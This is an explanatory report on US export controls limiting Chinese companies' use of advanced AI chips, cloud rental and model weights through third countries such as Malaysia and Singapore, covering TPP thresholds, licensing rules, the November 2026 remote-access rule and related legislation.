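# US Restrictions on Chinese Firms' Use of AI Chips, Cloud Computing and Model Weights Through Third Countries

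## How Chinese companies can use American AI chips outside China

The United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. Companies use these chips to train AI models, by processing enormous amounts of data until the model performs well, and then to run the finished models for users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, set out the first restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later, BIS (2023) explained in more detail that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

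Export controls apply to goods, but people can use a chip from far away. An engineer in Beijing can train a model over the internet on processors in Malaysia. Chinese companies have used chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere. Some of this activity was lawful and some was smuggling. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for arrangements that had mostly gone ahead without them.

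### Which chips the controls cover

US export law gives controlled goods classification numbers, and the one for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Servers and other computers that contain such chips have numbers of their own, and the controls cover them as well. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS defined in its October 2023 rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

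MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which AI models do over and over. The industry counts each one as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied, or the higher number of bits if they differ. If the chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

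The H200, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second by Nvidia's specifications, or roughly 990 MacTOPS. The formula gives 2 × 990 × 8, a TPP of about 15,800. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs at half the speed but the bit length doubles. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for "sparse" matrices, where the chip can skip zeros, but BIS counts only the dense figure. The result is consistent with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which names the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP under 21,000. For whole data centres, the useful measure is aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips, which is about 15.8 million for a thousand H200s.

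Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are subject to export controls, and the H200 has more than three times that threshold. Chips with a lower TPP can also be controlled if their performance density is high enough. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic circuits made with non-planar transistors.

| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
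|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as gaming processors, stay outside 3A090 unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

### Exports, licences and country groups

The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the EAR, an export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's user or use within one foreign country, so a server can be transferred without being moved.

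Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and many of these chips never pass through the United States. The US regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to foreign-made items produced using US technology. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to destinations worldwide, and it kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

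A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS publishes in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case, and this can depend on whether the transaction is an export or a reexport. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed case by case applications to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to users in China, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. Sending the same chips to China from a warehouse in a third country is a reexport, for which BIS presumes denial. It also presumes denial for more powerful chips.

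A company that meets the conditions of a licence exception does not need to apply for a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), for instance, contains two exceptions for some of the less powerful controlled items. Notified Advanced Computing requires the seller to notify BIS before a shipment to China, while Advanced Computing Authorized lets sellers ship to a number of less sensitive countries without notifying BIS.

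US export rules identify sensitive countries through lists called Country Groups. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and they name Macau separately but treat it the same way. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:4 lists those that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS's 2023 rule required licences for advanced chips going to countries in any of these groups, except those also in A:5 or A:6, which list closer partners. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule replaced this with a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS never enforced it. In November 2026 BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the older country scope.

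Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were outside that older scope, and BIS added them by name in November 2026. Before then, a data-centre company in any of these countries could in practice buy H200s without a licence, as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

### Who takes part in a training run abroad

Several companies usually stand between the chip and the person using it. In a hypothetical but typical case, Nvidia designs the chip in California and a contract manufacturer makes it in Taiwan. A server builder, also in Taiwan, mounts eight of the chips in a machine and ships it to Johor, in southern Malaysia. One company there owns the data centre, and another, the cloud operator, owns the servers inside and sells time on them. The customer, called the tenant, is a company registered in Singapore whose parent company is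 based in Hangzhou, in eastern China.

The server builder's shipment to Johor is a reexport, and the server builder must check whether it needs a licence. The ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the goods, is harder to identify. Under one licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, for small amounts of computing power, the ultimate consignee was the company that owned the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). By that definition, the cloud operator in Johor is the consignee, and the tenant and the parent in Hangzhou are not part of the transaction.

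BIS has since begun to require applicants seeking case-by-case review for H200s going to China to list any remote end users who are in China or several other countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The consignee must also screen its customers. These duties fall on the companies that have the relevant information. Nvidia may know only the server builder, while the cloud operator has the tenant's name on a contract, though it may need a company register to find the parent in Hangzhou. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, BIS's November 2026 rule, can require a data centre's owner or operator to obtain a licence if it takes on large Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

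### Four routes to the same computing power

The most direct route is to buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary. For example, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore to order servers for a data centre there. The chips would never enter China, but a Chinese parent would control them. Such purchases have required a licence since 17 November 2023, because BIS considers where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm note, reports that some in the industry were unsure whether this requirement still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, because the requirement predated that rule.

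Such a licence is hard to get because BIS presumes denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, even for H200 chips. Under the rules as written, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s delivered to Shanghai than for the same chips delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore.

Chinese companies can rent American AI chips instead of buying them. A cloud company with no Chinese parent buys the chips, installs them in a third country and sells time on them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. The cloud company keeps ownership of the chips, and only data travels between the data centre and China. The customer sends instructions and training material and receives the results. In its advisory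 opinions, BIS had treated this access as a service rather than an export of the chip, so a rental did not in itself need a licence. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence for the chips in a data centre that supplies Chinese-headquartered customers on a large scale. BIS (2026) described the rule's aim as bringing the protections on remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

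Renting chips can be very similar to buying them. A cloud company might order a cluster for a single Chinese customer that commits in advance to renting all of its capacity for several years. The customer then has nearly everything an owner has except title to the machines. In the November 2026 rule, BIS made assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

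A front company is a buyer with no visible Chinese connection that orders servers and gives the supplier a false end user, destination or description of the goods. The controlled chips then go to someone other than the declared recipient, which export lawyers call diversion. Often the chips enter the declared country first and then go on to China. They can also stay in the declared country, in a data centre where an undisclosed Chinese company uses them, and from outside this may look exactly like a lawful rental. Rental and diversion need separate treatment even when the machines, country and final user are the same, because they differ in what the buyer told the supplier and what the supplier knew. No rule change since 2022 has made diversion lawful.

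The remaining route is to train a model outside China and copy it into the country. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company can do the training, the most demanding part of the work, on bought or rented chips in Malaysia, then copy the file to China and run the model there on whatever hardware it has. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS removed the classification in November 2026.

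A company in China can also use a model, its own or somebody else's, over the internet while the weights stay abroad, so that neither chips nor weights enter China. In August 2026, BIS's conditions for approved data centres abroad, as reproduced on the regulations website CustomsMobile, let operators store weights under 4E091 only in certain countries or with certain owners, but did not prohibit them from offering access to models over the internet.

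### The main rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS released the first controls on advanced AI chips and on items for supercomputers in China.
- **January 2023:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to Macau.
- **17 November 2023:** BIS's TPP thresholds, wider country scope and headquarters test took effect.
- **April 2024:** BIS set out separate licence exceptions for shipments with and without prior notice.
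- **October 2024:** BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened a programme of advance approval to data centres abroad.
- **December 2024:** BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the foreign direct product rule and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on some model weights.
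- **16 January 2025:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks on the manufacture of advanced chips.
- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **30 September 2025:** BIS published the "affiliates rule", on companies that blacklisted firms own; a notice in the Federal Register (2025) stayed it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.
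- **15 January 2026:** BIS moved exports of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirmed that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies' subsidiaries abroad still need a licence.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS's remote access rule took effect, with licences for data centres serving Chinese-headquartered customers and for five more countries, and the AI Diffusion Rule ended.

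## Why renting a chip abroad did not count as an export

The legal case for renting dates from January 2009, when few people trained AI models on rented machines. A company had asked BIS whether the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, in which customers use other people's computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied by letter that selling computing power was a service outside the EAR. Cloud companies have based their compliance work on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Wise (2026), a partner at Crowell & Moring.

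### The argument in BIS's advisory opinions

BIS replied in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about particular facts. Its reasoning has three steps:

1. An export sends an item to someone. An item is a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" here means information such as manuals, plans and technical instructions.
2. A customer who sends jobs to a provider's computers and gets the results back receives no item from the provider.
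3. A company that only sells computing power therefore exports nothing, and the EAR do not apply to the sale.

BIS said the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

The company also asked who exports the results of a job. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States who has the authority of a main party to the transaction to control sending an item out of the country. BIS reasoned that the user benefits most from exporting the results, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the user's agent. But a user abroad cannot be the exporter either, because an exporter must be in the United States. So when a foreign customer downloaded its results, there was usually no exporter.

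In January 2011 BIS applied the same logic to cloud companies' foreign staff. The EAR treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to the foreign national's home country. BIS decided that a cloud provider made no deemed export when a foreign administrator monitored customers' controlled files, because the provider was not an exporter. In *Once More Unto the Breach* (Export Law Blog, 2011), the lawyer Clif Burns objected that a person can be a deemed exporter without being an exporter, which is why the rules call the export "deemed".

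BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the position to software that people use online without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so BIS found no export of software, though it said there might be an export of technology. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that the user works with the program exactly as if it were on their own hard drive. BIS's test depends on what the customer receives rather than what the customer can do. This distinction is important for AI chips because a company that wants to train a model needs to use the chips and has little reason to care who owns them.

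In June 2016 BIS also wrote a rule for customers who store controlled information in the cloud. As Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains, sending unclassified technology or source code to a foreign server is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end and does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. The export happens when the sender gives the password or key to someone abroad. The firm cautions that neither this rule nor the three opinions were meant to cover every kind of cloud computing.

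### Three tenants in Johor

The earlier example of the cloud operator in Johor illustrates the argument's scope. Before November 2026, the operator rents chips to a Singapore company with a parent in Hangzhou.

If the tenant uploads its data and code, trains a model and uses it online without downloading anything, the operator has not sent the tenant any item. If the chips reached Johor lawfully, renting them out adds no licence requirement, and unless the operator knows of a prohibited end use, it can ignore the tenant's parent company in Hangzhou.

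If the operator also gives the tenant a controlled program to install in Hangzhou, sending it from Malaysia to China is a reexport, and whether that needs a licence depends on how the EAR classify the program. Publicly available software, which includes many open-source tools, is outside the EAR. Unpublished manuals and technical advice can also be controlled, and National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warned that cloud companies could trigger the rules this way without realising it. The computing power is still a service. If the tenant runs the program on the operator's servers without downloading it, the 2014 opinion applies and no software is exported.

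The hardest case is a tenant that rents a whole cluster alone for several years. The 2009 argument appears to hold here too, since the tenant receives no item, but BIS was writing about shared systems and treated identifiable machines differently. A licence exception called APP covered shipments of certain computers, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. BIS decided that this condition still applied after a cloud company received the computers, except where the cloud spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which ones a user had reached. A sole tenant's machines can be identified, so that exception would not fit. The condition did not cover Chinese nationals, but it shows that BIS could restrict remote use as a condition of shipping the hardware, long before AI chips were an issue.

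The argument's first step also has a gap when a cluster has only one tenant, because an in-country transfer can happen without the chips moving. If the tenant becomes the cluster's new end user, the chips have been transferred to a company with a Chinese parent, and that has required a licence since November 2023. The 2009 letter does not discuss such transfers. BIS's *Advisory Opinions*, the agency's list of published letters, includes only three on cloud computing, about computing services, foreign staff and online software. A sole tenancy probably remained a service as long as the operator kept possession of the machines and ran them. The case for calling it a transfer would have been stronger if the tenant's own staff controlled the data hall.

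### What BIS could still restrict

BIS kept some control over computing services. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts the activities of "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and it can apply even when no controlled item is involved. In 2009 a US person needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missile work in or by a country in group D:4, which includes China. BIS confirmed that selling computing power could be such a service.

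"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a US person can have it without being certain. An American engineer who ran the Johor cluster and knew that a tenant was designing missiles in China would have needed a licence. The missile restriction depended on the country in which or for which the work was done, so a Chinese citizen working in Singapore did not trigger it by nationality alone. BIS added that Treasury sanctions might separately require a licence.

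On 13 May 2025 BIS applied these controls to AI training. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which the agency presented as an update to its advisory opinions, identifies three activities that may need a licence:

- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
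- transferring chips that a provider already has, within one country, knowing that the new user will train models for such a company;
- supporting such training as a US person, or doing any work that may assist it.

A licence requirement also depended on knowledge that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing that a customer was Chinese and was training a model was not enough. If the Johor tenant was building a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, the operator did not need a licence under this policy. The operator could need one if the tenant said that a military-intelligence agency would use the model to analyse intercepted messages.

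Most customers would not volunteer this, and BIS warned companies that they may not "self-blind", meaning avoid finding out to escape a licence requirement. The law firm Miller & Chevalier read the statement as a warning to cloud providers that customers headquartered in China might be training models for these purposes, which could let BIS treat a provider as having known in some cases. On that reading, a provider that asked no questions was taking a risk it had not faced in 2009. The policy still had a limited reach, because BIS defined training as feeding large quantities of data into a model to improve its performance, which does not include running a finished model.

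BIS also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training such models for Chinese-headquartered companies, even if the training broke no rule. A Malaysian operator that depends on Nvidia could then lose access to new chips, which could be worse for it than a fine.

### The proposal to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department had tried another approach in January 2024, when it proposed requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (rented computing resources such as servers and storage) to set up "customer identification programs" for their foreign customers. The proposal's legal basis was a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, so the department did not have to argue that renting out a computer was an export.

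The proposal's main requirement applied to American providers, so it would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own servers in Johor. American providers would have had to identify their customers, but would not have needed an export licence to serve Chinese ones. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

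### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill as H.R. 2683 in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

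The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a bill printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US export jurisdiction, through a network connection, from a different location. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition does not mention chips, China or any amount of computing power. The bill would allow penalties for providing access as well as for using it. Negligence could be enough for a civil penalty, but the bill would not change the intent required for criminal penalties.

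During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the definition was limited to persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The House text has no such limit. His description fits the Senate's version, S. 3519, which Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, analyses the Senate's narrower wording.

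| | House, H.R. 2683 | Senate, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which gives controlled goods their classification numbers |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
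| Uses named | None | Includes training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance |

The Senate bill was still waiting for a vote at the end of July 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) suggested at the time that Congress might instead attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, names three export-control measures in the bill, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them.

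### Objections to controlling remote access

Much of the criticism of the House bill concerns its scope. Latham & Watkins notes that it would let BIS regulate far more than AI chips, and IAPS warns that an overly broad law could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software services. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the Secretary must first find a serious risk, which suggests that some cloud services would be unaffected. Commerce would also have to tell two congressional committees what risk a planned regulation addresses and how it might affect the economy, but this is a weak check because the committees could not veto the regulation.

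IAPS thinks the Senate bill, by contrast, is too narrow. It covers a company that rents bare machines and installs its own training software, but not one that uses a managed platform, where the provider also runs the software. A Chinese company could therefore avoid the control by buying a different service on the same chips. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms while still limiting the bill to items on the Commerce Control List.

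The House wording appears to go further and cover finished software used online, which could include American AI models. Present law is unclear on this. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer two of its models to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access to the models, but IAPS considers it unclear whether the letter covered online use that does not move the weights. IAPS sees a statute as a chance to set clear limits on BIS's power over such use.

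Enforcement raises privacy concerns because it requires providers to know more about their customers. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a cloud provider could not see which application a customer was running. A control on particular uses, such as training a model for surveillance, pushes providers to inspect what customers are running on servers that may hold personal data or trade secrets. Latham & Watkins suggest that providers consider checking users' locations and logging who uses their systems. A control based on who owns the customer and how much computing power it rents is less intrusive, since a provider can apply it using contracts, company registers and bills.

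Cloud companies also stand to lose business. Wise expects the bill to disrupt cloud companies' compliance operations significantly, and Latham & Watkins advise customers to plan for losing access while a licence application is pending. In its response to the customer-identification proposal, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition stressed that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses, for which fixed compliance costs are harder to absorb. In November 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by the former Republican congressman Tiahrt, opposed adding chip export controls to the defence bill, arguing that they would harm the American industry.

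Representative Bill Huizenga replied in the House debate that if a Chinese company cannot buy a chip, it should not be able to rent one either. This is a good argument for consistency, but it does not address the cost of restricting rentals. Supporters also need to show that the rented computing power is worth restricting, and IAPS cites reports that it could raise China's total computing power by about 60 per cent in 2026.

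### What a statute would add after November 2026

When McCormick introduced the Senate bill, he argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for training a model remotely on American chips. Less than a year later, BIS did much of this under existing law. The licence in its November 2026 rule covers the export, reexport or transfer of chips to data centres, but the reason for requiring it is the chips' remote use by large Chinese customers. BIS called this "a logical extension of existing controls", and it resembles the old APP condition on who could use a computer after it was shipped.

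BIS could therefore keep the central claim of the 2009 opinion. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the rule as materially narrowing the old position without entirely overturning it.

The approach is most open to challenge when the chips have already arrived. If the Johor operator bought its servers for Malaysian customers and later takes on a large Chinese tenant, nothing is shipped, so BIS can require a licence only by treating the new business as an in-country transfer. The operator could answer that it still owns and runs the machines and is only selling a service. Under the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could require a licence for the access itself, without having to show that anything had been transferred.

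A statute could also cover chips inside the United States. According to Latham & Watkins, Chinese users had generally been free to rent chips both there and abroad. The November rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover a chip that stays in a data centre in Virginia, whoever rents it. The House and Senate definitions could both cover that chip.

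Neither bill would close these gaps immediately. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a licence, and it could choose to cover very little.

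## When a company outside China counts as Chinese

Whether an exporter needs a US licence to deliver chips to Malaysia can depend on whether the buyer is Chinese and, since 19 November 2026, on whether the data centre's customers are Chinese. It is hard to tell whether a company is Chinese when it has its registered office in one country, its managers in another and its shareholders in several more.

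### Location, incorporation, headquarters and ownership

Regulators could use any of four tests. One is a location test, based on where a company operates or receives its goods. An exporter can apply it by checking the delivery address, but a Chinese company can get around it by opening an office in Singapore.

An incorporation test classifies a company by the country under whose law it exists. Anyone can check this in a company register, but it is a poor guide to who runs the business. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, run their businesses from China, but their parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

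A headquarters test depends on where a company's leaders direct it from, and it can take the parent company into account too. A company should not be able to escape the test through paperwork alone, because its executives would have to move. The test is also harder for an exporter to check.

An ownership test is based on a definite number, the percentage of a company's shares that Chinese owners hold. The AI developer Anthropic applies a majority-ownership test to its own customers. But a shareholder can sometimes control a company with less than half of its shares, and investors can own most of a company without running it.

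US controls on advanced chips cover both operations in China and companies headquartered there, so an exporter needs a licence to supply an American company's laboratory in Shanghai or a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. BIS wrote a separate rule for companies owned by blacklisted firms, but has suspended it.

### How the headquarters test changed place in the rules

BIS introduced the headquarters test on 17 November 2023, in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. It was an end-user control, so the licence requirement depended on who received the chips. It covered any entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country. An exporter therefore has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent. A Singapore company counts as Chinese, for example, if it is owned by a Dutch holding company that belongs to a company in Hangzhou.

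Some ownership chains do not end in a single parent company. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, people asked in 2023 whether an entity could have several ultimate parents. BIS did not answer in its 2026 guidance, though it used the plural "ultimate parent companies" in one place. The answer matters for a joint venture that a Chinese and a Malaysian company own equally. If both partners are ultimate parents, the venture needs a licence to buy the chips, but if only one can be, somebody has to decide which.

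In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips (3A090.a) and servers containing them. This made a separate requirement for Chinese companies abroad redundant for these items, so BIS moved it into the worldwide requirement in section 742.6. The headquarters test for the weaker 3A090.b chips stayed in section 744.23.

The move caused trouble in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. The only provision that required a licence to sell a top chip to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia was now part of a requirement that BIS had said it would mostly ignore, and BIS did not explain which part it would still enforce. On the most permissive reading, the subsidiary needed a licence for the weaker chips but could buy the stronger ones without one.

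BIS rejected that reading a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), because the headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The wording of the rules favours BIS. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* that the May 2025 announcement did not repeal anything, and the worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations until November 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress that its non-enforcement policy needed to take effect. An exporter that shipped to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence would therefore have had to rely on an announcement about requirements that were new in 2025. The exporter could still complain that BIS had not told companies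 how to separate the old requirement from the new ones.

### What officials and companies thought the law was

BIS published its guidance on Sunday 31 May 2026. An anonymous memo dated two days earlier, "The floodgates have quietly opened", argued that the United States effectively had no restrictions left on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. Hawkins reported in Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that people outside the administration had written the memo and that it spread rapidly through the government.

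Officials disagreed about whether sales to Chinese companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia had been legal before the guidance came out. Some believed that BIS's decisions in May 2025 had made them legal. A BIS official told Bloomberg that the loophole had never existed and that anyone who had made such a sale without a licence had broken the law.

Exporters' behaviour gives BIS's position some support. They had continued to apply for licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which suggests they thought such sales needed a licence. But some export-control practitioners said privately that the licence requirement had not been in effect.

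The memo also alleged that in spring 2026 BIS gave a company a written advisory opinion confirming that it needed no licence for such sales in most countries. The memo offered no evidence, and the BIS official called the claim false. When Bloomberg asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records. Such a document would badly weaken BIS's position, since it would show that the agency had itself read the rules as allowing these sales without a licence.

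In a letter of 17 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked for everything BIS had written to companies since May 2025 about licences for Chinese-headquartered buyers (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She set a deadline of 7 August.

Warren and another Democrat, Andy Kim, had already argued in *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure* that the administration's failure to update the rules "may have inadvertently allowed" advanced chips to reach Chinese companies, and had called for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of a House panel on China, praised BIS for closing the loophole, though BIS maintained that no loophole had existed.

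### Who may have bought chips in the interval

*US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (Reuters, 2026) gives the largest estimate, hundreds of thousands of exported chips. The figure comes from one anonymous person in the chip industry with detailed knowledge of the supply chain. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through the loophole, "very likely at scale". Neither account identifies a buyer or a shipment.

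Bloomberg mentioned Alibaba as a company that the loophole might have allowed to buy servers legally, but Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had taken place. Asia Times wrote that Chinese firms' overseas units had bought high-end servers freely.

Nvidia denied that the issue affected its business. BIS had sent it an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company, so Nvidia needed a licence for such sales regardless of the doubt about the general rule. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, faced its own restrictions.

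These letters leave a gap, because a server builder that had not received one would have had to rely on the general rule. An Nvidia spokesperson said its partners had always acted as though there were no loophole. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the licence applications for Alibaba suggest that this was true of at least some sellers.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that BIS's decision in the guidance to let data centres keep using their chips suggests that American firms had illegally sold such chips to Chinese firms. FDD also points to a surge in purchase orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate.

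Both points are weak evidence of sales to Chinese subsidiaries. BIS might have wanted to reassure data-centre operators without knowing of any unlawful sale, and orders would have risen during a boom in data-centre construction even if every buyer had been Malaysian or American. Chinese subsidiaries may have bought very large numbers of chips, but nobody has published records that show it.

### What existing data centres could keep doing

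BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise complied with the EAR to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of their equipment "until further notice".

Without this assurance, the guidance could have caused problems for companies that had never bought a chip. General Prohibition 10 bars people from knowingly dealing with items exported in violation of the EAR, so a technician who repaired an unlawfully exported server could commit a separate violation. Baker McKenzie read the assurance as relief from this prohibition, but noted that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator. The firm advised operators to recheck their obligations when they took on new customers or added capacity.

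The assurance covered the continued operation of data centres but not the seller's liability. BIS pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign of more enforcement to come. FDD objected to letting Chinese firms keep benefiting from unlawful purchases and wanted the Commerce Department to begin revoking their access.

On 17 June, BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covered servers and other products containing 3A090.a chips as well as the chips themselves. Server builders, who had the most reason to be unsure, could no longer argue that the guidance did not apply to them.

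### Chips made to order for Chinese companies

The guidance also left open a dispute over chips that a Chinese company's overseas unit designs itself instead of buying from Nvidia. The unit can order these from a contract manufacturer, or foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan. In an earlier case that became public in 2024, TSMC made processors, possibly millions of them, for a company that passed them on to Huawei.

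BIS responded in January 2025 with a due diligence rule for foundries. A foundry must presume that an advanced chip it makes is a controlled data-centre chip in 3A090.a unless certain checks show otherwise. This presumption determines only the chip's classification, not whether the foundry needs a licence to send it to a customer in Singapore. The licence requirement for such a shipment had come from the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied it worldwide.

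If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, the foundry could presume that the chip was controlled and still ship it to Singapore without a licence. The headquarters test would stop the sale if the foundry knew the customer had a Chinese parent. It would be much less effective against a front company whose parent the foundry did not know about, the kind of customer that had prompted the due diligence rule.

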